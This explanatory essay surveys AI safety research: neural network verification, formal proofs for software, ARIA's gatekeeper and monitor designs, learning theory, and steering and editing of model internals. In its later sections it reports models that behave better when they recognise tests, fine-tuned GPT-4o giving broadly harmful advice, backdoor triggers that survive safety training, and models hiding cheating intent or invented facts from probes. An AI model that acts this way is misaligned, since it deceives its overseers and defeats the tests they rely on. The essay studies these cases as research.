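Researchers test network verifiers against each other every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams, and the following year's results list 13 tools. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in 1,182. Its results on some of the problem sets were:

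| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Flying a simulated drone | 275 | The drone is stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | A sentence and its paraphrases get the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Classifying photos with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
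| Classifying photos into 100 kinds | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying photos with VGG-16 | 138 million | Same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Tools for verifying the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each, have improved a lot. The first verifiers took from seconds to days per property and did not finish some of them, whereas the best tools now solve all 186 problems within a time limit of about two minutes each.

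Progress on larger networks has been slower. VGG-16, the largest network, has been in the competition since 2022, and some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of photos correctly. Another tool, ACT, proved all 200 of the transformer problems, but a frontier language model has more than a million times as many parameters as these transformers.

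The properties are also modest: for the transformers, each colour value in a photo can change by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. People can write this specification because it involves only pixels and labels. It does not require the network to recognise the same object from another angle or in the rain. Many networks fail such tests unless developers train them to pass, and that training makes them less accurate. One network trained for changes of up to 2 classified 84 per cent of photos correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66 per cent would stay correct under any such change. For a network trained for changes of up to 8, the figures were about 57 and 35 per cent.

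The sentence problems are closer to what a chatbot's developers might want to prove. One of the two networks is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks every point in a box drawn around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. It found a counterexample in 61 per cent of the boxes across both networks. However, a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and the verifier does not check the language model that produces the numbers.

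In the drone problems, the world model is a small neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves, so the proofs hold for that approximation. Another set of problems checks learned safety margins, similar to *m* for the robot, in control tasks described by two to six numbers. α,β-CROWN proved six of those 12 margins and refuted the other six.

Verifiers can have bugs too. The organisers counted 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. None of these errors came from Vibecheck, which Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. When a verifier reports that a property holds, people usually have to trust it, because verifiers are not required to output a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require such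 proofs eventually.

These methods, unlike the compact proofs for networks that find the largest number, do not require anyone to explain how the network works. People can therefore verify a network without understanding it any better.

### Proofs about ordinary software

Verification has gone further with ordinary programs, which people write in separate parts with known purposes. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code needed 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Testers later mounted sustained attacks on real machines, including a manned helicopter, and verified components such as seL4 withstood them.

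AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing "fuzz tests", which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for crashes. It turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input could cause a crash. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier developed compact proofs for neural networks.

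EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and to a model of the processor and operating system. To complete the proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. One bug, described in RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, appeared only when an image file was about 64 megabytes and the program used over 2 gigabytes of memory. A proof has to cover such a file, which a fuzz test is very unlikely to try.

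The proofs described in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) would take a person almost 28 years to read, at one line per second for 1,800 hours a year. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker Rocq examined every line.

The project could cover so many libraries partly because "does not crash" means much the same for every program. But a program can run without crashing and still be wrong, like a calculator that answers 5 to every question. To prove that a program does its job, someone has to specify the job. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows its exact published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации* (2026). There is no equally exact standard for being a helpful and honest assistant.

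### The limits of a world model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that supporters of this approach have overlooked problems engineers have known about for decades. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for proving what an AI's actions will cause. Even with such rules, measuring the state of the world accurately enough to apply them would be very hard.

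Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists don't know what every part of the human genome does. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that verified tools could compete with generally capable AI, so he doesn't consider them a substitute for making that AI safe.

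Harm is at least as hard to specify as biology is to model. A rule against causing any injury would stop an AI from helping surgeons, while a rule against only unjustified injury depends on what counts as unjustified, which people have argued about for millennia. Limiting the probability of harm doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to define harm.

Supporters can reply that many useful properties don't require a model of biology or a definition of harm. For instance, engineers could prove that a computer system's software gives an AI running on it no access to other machines. The proof would need a model of the hardware, but people designed and documented that hardware. Chip makers already prove that parts of their designs are correct, such as the circuits for division, and test the rest. Supporters also expect AI to get better at building models, and they argue that people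 need stronger defences now that attackers can use AI too.

Engineers can also avoid verifying the complicated part of a system. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes a main controller combined with a monitor and a backup controller. In the warehouse, any neural network could drive the robot while a few lines of code calculated *m* and applied the brakes when it reached zero. The proof would cover only the monitor, the brakes and the person, so it would hold whatever the network did.

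This works if there is a safe action to fall back on and a reliable way to tell when to take it. A warehouse robot can stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A chatbot can stop writing, but a monitor would need to recognise a harmful answer to stop it, which brings back the problem of defining harm. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest against proofs of broad claims, such as that an AI will never hurt anyone, and much weaker against proofs about a particular machine or program.

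### What happened to the gatekeeper plan

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI with mathematical guarantees could do valuable work in areas such as energy. He hoped this would build support for a rule that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

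In late 2025 ARIA cancelled a phase that would have trained AI systems specifically for this work. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary abilities, and that the agency would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA moved the phase's £18 million to tools that help AI agents write models and proofs.

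Ammann, who now directs the programme, also writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. So the agency dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. It has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can write proofs for widely used software and hardware. Some of this work aims to contain AI agents, and some to protect the code on millions of Android devices.

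The change is weak evidence about whether the original design could work, because ARIA stopped before finding out. But it does show a weakness in the plan. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that passes through it, and anyone with a copy of an openly available model can run it without one. Secure software offers some protection even against an AI that nobody has verified. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its goals for physical systems remain ambitious. Ammann accepts that it may not be feasible to prove in the ordinary way that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She hopes AI can instead learn a safety margin for such a system, which a small checker could then confirm.

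### Certified but not understood

Mathematicians have recently had to ask what a proof is worth if nobody understands it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two organisations that work on Lean reviewed the code and confirmed the proof, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects to be satisfied with a proof that passes the computer's check. But in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he says he does "not yet" understand this one.

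Many mathematicians regard that understanding as the purpose of their work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, calls for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematics research. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, welcomed the declaration and told Universiteit Leiden (2026), "The goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics." By that standard, a checked proof that nobody can yet explain leaves much of the work undone. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, told Associated Press that the journey from the announcement to real understanding would be long and difficult.

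Safety is different, because a guarantee is valuable even to people who can't follow the proof. A warehouse worker mainly wants the robot not to hit her. If it has been proven that the robot won't, and the proof's assumptions are true, she is protected whether or not anyone has read the proof.

However, somebody has to understand what the proof establishes. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, and mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before Claude proved it. The specification for a powerful AI might be long and new, and a proof could pass the checker even if the specification contained a mistake. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine these most carefully.

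A system that is certified but not understood therefore meets part of the goal. People control the behaviour they managed to specify, but they can't explain the rest or predict what the system will do when an assumption fails. Suppose a smoother warehouse floor halves the robot's braking power. An engineer who understands the margin can recalculate it in a minute. Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second now takes two seconds, in which the robot travels 2 metres and the person 3, so the robot has to start braking at 7 metres instead of 4.5. If the certificate were a million lines that nobody could follow, she would have to ask an AI to search for a new one, without knowing whether one existed.

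## A scientific theory of what training produces

A theory of training would predict what a neural network will learn from the data, the objective and the architecture. Developers could then work out the effect of changing the data before training, as an engineer who understands a robot's safety margin can recalculate it for a smoother floor. Nobody can currently do this, so developers who change the data have to train the network again and examine it to find out what it has learned.

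Mechanistic interpretability studies a finished model, and its findings may not hold for other models. For example, researchers found that similar networks learned different ways to add. A theory of training would apply to many models, including ones nobody has trained yet.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is already emerging. The paper calls it "learning mechanics" because training moves a network through the space of possible parameters much as forces move an object. Researchers know the exact rule for each training step, but the result is hard to predict because billions of parameters affect one another.

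Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. Suppose a network multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*, its only two parameters, and must learn to multiply by *s*. Its overall multiplier is *a* = *uv*. If *u* and *v* start equal and training takes tiny steps to reduce the loss ½(*s* − *a*)², then *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*). Growth starts slowly when *a* is tiny, speeds up, and then levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Starting from 0.001, *a* gets halfway to its target after about 1.0 units of time if *s* is 4, and after about 3.5 if *s* is 1. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger networks of this kind, with suitable data and starting parameters, learn each pattern in the data along its own curve of this shape. They therefore learn strong patterns first, and each one fairly suddenly. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

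Other results come from imagining networks with infinitely many neurons, as physicists imagine a gas with infinitely many particles. This work showed that the scale of a network's output can determine whether its neurons learn anything recognisable. In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons lined up with those three. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, although the loss still fell.

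Simon and colleagues also list regularities that researchers found by experiment, as Kepler found the laws of planetary motion before Newton explained them. One concerns the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends around the current parameters. If the loss is ½*cx*², where *c* is the curvature, and the step size is η, each training step multiplies *x* by (1 − η*c*). With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies *x* by −0.5, so *x* gets closer to the minimum at 0, but a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so *x* gets further away. Training is stable only when the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Theorists can largely explain why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

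A trained classifier's last layer also tends to gather all examples of a class around one point, with the points for different classes equally far apart. A rougher regularity is that the first layer's weights come to favour the input changes that most affect the output.

Developers can also use the theory to work out how to scale certain settings with a network's width, so they can find a good step size on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Different networks often learn similar things. Image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures, which suggests that a single explanation could cover them all. The internal representations of different models also seem to become more alike as models improve, but how much depends on how researchers measure similarity.

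### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. Interpretability researchers often assume that a model represents features as directions, or that a circuit occupies only a few parts of the network. A theory could show when training produces such structure. It might also supply a formal definition of a feature, which the field still lacks. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific mechanisms to explain, such as the sine waves that some networks use to add numbers.

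They leave a model's abilities, personality and goals to a third level, "psychology", and say learning mechanics is the furthest from it. They also accept that their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Whether training will produce a deceptive model is a question about psychology, so the theory could do what they intend without answering it.

### What scaling laws predict

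Scaling laws show how useful a theory of averages can be, and how much it can miss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that developers most often use:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β.

Here *L* is the average loss on new text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers fit the other numbers to the results of training runs. The constant *e* is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its data became.

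To illustrate with invented values, let *e* be 1.7, *a* and *b* both 400, and α and β both 1/3. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, would have a loss of 1.7 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3. Making the model and the data eight times larger halves the 0.4 and the 0.2, which gives 2.0. Another eightfold increase in both gives 1.85. Each step takes about 64 times as much computation as the one before, for half the improvement. A company can use such a formula to estimate the loss of an expensive model from the losses of cheaper ones.

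But suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication problem, and the larger model learns to multiply, which cuts its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0003, a thousandth of the drop from 2.3 to 2.0. So someone could forecast the average loss very accurately and still not know whether the model will be able to multiply.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that as models grow, their performance on some tasks gets worse, rises and falls, or follows no trend. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their sizes or architectures differ, as long as they were trained on the same mix of data. Researchers can therefore measure how a known ability varies with the loss, but they can't do this for an ability that nobody has thought to test. A model's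 aims are even harder to infer from the loss, because two models with the same loss could act very differently in situations absent from the training data.

Researchers also don't fully know why the loss follows a power law. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gave the first quantitative prediction of an exponent for language models trained on real text, for the case where data is the limiting factor. The prediction uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. A correlation half as strong takes roughly four times as much text to detect, so more data should help a model use more distant words. The formula has no adjustable numbers and closely matched experiments on two sets of text. Simon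 and colleagues cite this work as progress but say that no theory can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings.

### Counting the directions that matter

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, might reveal changes that the average loss does not show. It builds on the fact that many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron (including any constant it adds) and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. The theory's central quantity, the local learning coefficient λ, measures how many directions in parameter space the data effectively determine.

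Near a solution, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If two parameters *u* and *v* have the loss *u*² + *v*², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², an opposite change in *v* cancels any change in *u*, so the settings fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. Each direction that the data fix firmly adds ½ to λ, and a free direction adds nothing.

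After *n* training examples, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is its loss. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is 10 higher. The simpler solution A is preferred until about 9,100 examples, when 0.01*n* overtakes 10 log *n* and B becomes preferred. Such a switch would help to explain why networks sometimes acquire an ability suddenly. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, which weighs all possible parameter settings, and not for the gradient descent that developers use.

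*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on a language model with about 3 million parameters. The researchers estimated λ throughout training and used the points where it levelled off to divide training into five stages. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow the current one. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Over the next two stages, up to step 17,000, it built a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it then. The researchers found no important change in the fifth stage.

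They also trained a small network to infer a mathematical rule from examples in its input. In two later stages, also identified from λ, the network kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. A developer watching only the average loss would probably have missed this. But λ shows only that something has changed, and people still have to find out what. λ also fell during some stages, which the theory doesn't fully explain.

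The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B matches brackets. They measured the importance of each of its 144 parts by removing it, then compared the results with estimates of λ for each part. At the end of training, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on natural text. They also tracked a simpler measure of how tightly the data constrain each part. Changes in this measure had a typical correlation of 0.51 with changes in the part's own importance, and 0.50 with changes in the importance of the model's parts in general. The measure therefore mostly follows a trend across the whole model and is a poor guide to which part is changing.

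### Older hopes for a theory of agents and concepts

Some researchers wanted a theory that would apply to any advanced AI, however people built it. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on "agent foundations", the study of what good reasoning and decision-making look like for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about and has limited time to think.

Its best-known result is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it doesn't explain how to assign probabilities to a distant digit of π that the reasoner hasn't calculated. Logical induction treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, it learns to give each possible digit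 a probability of about 10 per cent until it has time to calculate the digit. The method is far too slow for practical use, and nothing guarantees that training a neural network produces a reasoner of this kind.

MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. Soares wrote in 2020 that this push had "largely failed". In a January strategy update, MIRI (2024) prioritized policy and communications because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without government action. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results soon enough. Their decision is much stronger evidence about how long they expected the work to take than about whether a theory of agents is possible.

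John Wentworth, an independent researcher, asks whether an AI's concepts will match ours. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds will settle on the same concepts because of how the world is structured. *Natural Latents* (2025), which he wrote with David Lorell, gives conditions under which two agents' concepts must correspond.

Suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and splits the results into two halves. Either half is enough to estimate the bias fairly well, and once someone knows the bias, the first half doesn't help predict the second. A quantity with both properties is called a natural latent. Now suppose an AI uses some other summary, *M*, that also accounts for everything the halves have in common, so the halves are independent given *M*. In the idealised case where each half reveals the bias exactly, anyone who knows *M* can work out the bias, whatever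 form *M* takes, because two independent sources can't both determine something that still varies. The full result also allows for approximations.

This is a reason to expect some shared concepts, but only where natural latents exist. Nobody has shown that honesty or harm is a natural latent, and the theorem doesn't locate concepts inside a network. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect trained systems to use natural latents, but no proof that they do.

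### From general laws to a particular model

Learning mechanics mostly aims to predict averages accurately, which is less than safety requires. A life insurer can predict fairly well how many of 100,000 customers will die next year, but not which ones. A developer has to worry about how one particular model will behave in what may be millions of unusual situations.

A theory could still give developers more control if it predicted which data would produce the behaviour they want. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried this with networks that judge whether brackets are correctly nested. They left out all training strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. On the omitted strings, a network that checks the nesting scores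 near 100 per cent and one that counts scores near zero. The average over 100 networks was 31 per cent.

Singular learning theory predicts that when two solutions have the same loss, learning favours the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training examples that raised λ more for one rule than for the other. Strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised it more for the nesting rule. Both rules reject these strings, so the right answers fit either rule. Yet when the researchers added more of these strings, all 100 retrained networks learned to count, and the average score fell to 0.4 per cent.

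Steering networks towards nesting worked less well, raising the average score only to 49.7 per cent. Wang and Murfet had chosen examples to raise λ, the theory's measure of complexity, for counting. The examples instead lowered λ for both rules, and the score rose because they lowered it more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which assumes very small changes to the data, may not hold for changes as large as the ones they made.

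The researchers influenced how networks would handle unfamiliar inputs before training them, rather than correcting finished models. But they knew both rules in advance and already had networks that used each one. Nobody could list all the rules that fit a frontier model's training data, let alone supply a network that uses each one. Shifting the average also leaves a developer unsure how the one model they release will behave, unless the effect is as strong as it was for counting.

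General laws can still help with particular models, as thermodynamics helped engineers design particular engines. For example, a theory might show that some kinds of training data make deception much more likely, or help interpretability researchers decide when to examine a model during training. Ngo's argument that nobody can foresee the uses of a fundamental discovery also applies. With current theories, though, developers would still have to examine the finished model to find out which solution it had learned.

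## Whether knowing the mechanism lets people change the behaviour

A developer who finds the part of a model that produces an unwanted behaviour may still not know how to change that behaviour. Researchers found that knowing where a model stores a fact was almost no help in deciding where to edit it, and that plain written instructions steer models better than most methods that change their activations. But they have also used knowledge of a model's internals to expose a misleading safety test and to help explain why training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave in general.

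### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing locates a fact in a model by corrupting the input and then restoring some of the model's original activations. For example, a model that reads "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy the original activations back into a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers presumably carry the fact.

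In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide which part of a model to edit. On average, it identified MLPs in the early and middle layers, so their editing method, ROME, changes one of these MLPs to make the model answer with another city instead of "Seattle". The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the researchers had found where the model stored its facts.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already produced correctly. They compared how strongly tracing linked each fact to each layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to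 94.8 per cent.

ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But tracing was hardly more useful with other editing methods, or when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact, and it never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. The experiments covered only simple facts in fairly small models.

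Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fits this explanation. When a model completed "Elon Musk was born in", words linked to South Africa first appeared among its top ten candidates for the next word at layer 39. After researchers edited the model to change his birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had only updated what the model knew about Musk, the new answer should have appeared at about the same layer as the old one.

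An edit that overrides a fact may leave the original in place. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) therefore studied how a model recalls a fact, not only which parts affect the answer. When a model is asked which sport an athlete plays, it first looks up information about the name in certain MLPs, and later parts turn this into an answer. The researchers trained probes to read the sport from the activations after each layer. The model was presumably looking up the sport in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, so the researchers retrained only the MLPs in those layers to make the model give a different sport.

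They then tried to restore the old facts by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the lost accuracy returned when causal tracing had chosen the parts to edit, compared with about 20 per cent for edits to the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. But most methods did about equally well when the task was to change the sport of every basketball player at once.

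Even a correct account of a mechanism can go out of date, because further training may move the mechanism. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its general knowledge. They updated only the 800 parts they had identified as the arithmetic circuit and froze the rest. This worked better than updating the whole model, but no better than updating 800 parts chosen at random.

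The circuit had shifted during training, especially in the attention layers. MLPs changed less, which may be why knowing the location helps somewhat more with facts. The results were much better when the researchers instead chose the parts that made up the circuit after an ordinary training run. But a developer would have to train the model once to find those parts, unless a theory of training could predict them.

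### Steering compared with asking

Steering leaves the parameters alone and changes the activations while the model runs. The simplest method calculates a direction for a concept,

**w** = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it),

and adds α**w** to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. Developers can also simply ask for what they want in the prompt.

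Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these approaches on two versions of Google's Gemma 2, using lists of 500 concepts. The model had to carry out an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

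3 / (1/*concept* + 1/*instruction* + 1/*fluency*),

which is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with 2 points for the concept and 1 for each of the others scores 1.2. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores nothing.

| Method | What it changes | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.894 |
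| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | The parameters, by small additions | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for steering | The activations | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | The activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | The activations | 0.165 |

The difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting concepts, but it was poor at steering the model. So a direction that people can use to detect a concept reliably may not be a good way to control it.

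Later work narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled sparse autoencoder features by matching them to the topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. On some topics, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting. Poor labels therefore seem to explain part of the original result. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product.

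Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained directions on pairs of answers with and without a concept, and came much closer to matching prompting. When the aim was to keep a concept out of the answers, their directions continued to work against hostile prompts that defeated a written instruction. An instruction is only part of the text that influences the model, so other text can override it, but a user's text can't remove a direction that the developer adds to the activations.

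In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied how exact the goal was, from general goals such as enthusiasm to exact ones such as the word "hooray". On the larger Gemma 2 model, the difference of averages scored 2.76 out of 4 for general goals but only 0.07 for exact ones. The newer trained directions fell from 2.94 to 1.72, while prompting stayed around 3. The trained directions did beat prompting on some personality traits, so steering seems better suited to broad tendencies than to precise requirements.

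These benchmarks favour prompting because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Safety researchers also have to consider models that understand an instruction but disobey it, which none of these benchmarks test for.

Steering one behaviour often changes others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three models. The effects were often lopsided. For example, steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The similarity between two behaviours' steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects, but another method could forecast many of them before steering. If such forecasts hold up, developers could at least reject interventions with bad side effects before using them.

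### A test that the model recognised

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model might have become safer, but it had also become much better at recognising tests.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to separate these explanations. They found a direction in the activations for the model's recognition that it was being tested. Researchers can find such a direction by contrasting a prompt that suggests a test with one that suggests real use. The team then subtracted the direction from the activations and reran the tests, and the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

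More tests of the same kind would probably have given the same false reassurance. Telling the model that a scenario was real might not have helped either, since a test could include the same statement. By changing the activations instead of the prompt, the researchers could make the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test.

The 8 per cent is a rough estimate of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing. The true rate could be higher, because steering removed only part of the suspicion, or lower, because steering may itself have caused some of the misbehaviour. Steering gave Anthropic a better test but did not improve the model's behaviour.

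### The persona behind broad misbehaviour

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause and published their findings in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They saw the same effect after training models on other kinds of bad advice. One model trained on wrong information about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted to make money quickly.

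The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training. They then steered the model with the features that had become more active to see which affected its behaviour. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model give harmful answers, and suppressing it improved the fine-tuned models' behaviour.

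This may explain why narrow training can have such broad effects. GPT-4o had already learned from its training text to represent villains. Strengthening that representation may be an easier way to produce bad code than learning a habit specific to code, but it also affects everything else the model writes.

Further training on about 120 examples of secure code also brought the measured misalignment back to zero. Developers could have tried this without knowing about the persona, so the discovery led more directly to the steering than to the retraining. But the discovery helps explain why so few examples were enough, and it gives developers a feature to watch during later training.

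Other faults may be much harder to remove. The toxic persona affected ordinary answers, so further training could correct it there. But a dormant fault, such as the planted 2024 trigger, can survive safety training.

### Choosing what a model learns

Developers could use knowledge of a model's internals to guide its training instead of repairing the finished model. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) calls this "intentional design" and compares it to genetic engineering, and ordinary training to selective breeding.

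Goodfire gives the example of a model trained on text that solves mathematical problems in the speech of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the pirate talk. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to calculate how much each training update would strengthen or weaken each labelled feature. A developer who reads the labels could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate talk. Goodfire also imagines having a language model decide what to accept from each example, following written principles.

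Deleting the part of the update that strengthens the pirate features doesn't work, because the training text still rewards pirate talk and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, but so far they mostly shape fairly simple behaviour.

Critics raise a similar objection to training against a probe. Suppose a probe gives high scores to activations that go with invented facts, and training penalises those scores. Gradient descent can lower the scores by making the model invent fewer facts, or by changing how the model represents them so that the probe no longer detects them. In the second case, the model still invents facts, and developers can no longer use the probe to catch it. This would resemble what happened at OpenAI when Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing that it was going to cheat.

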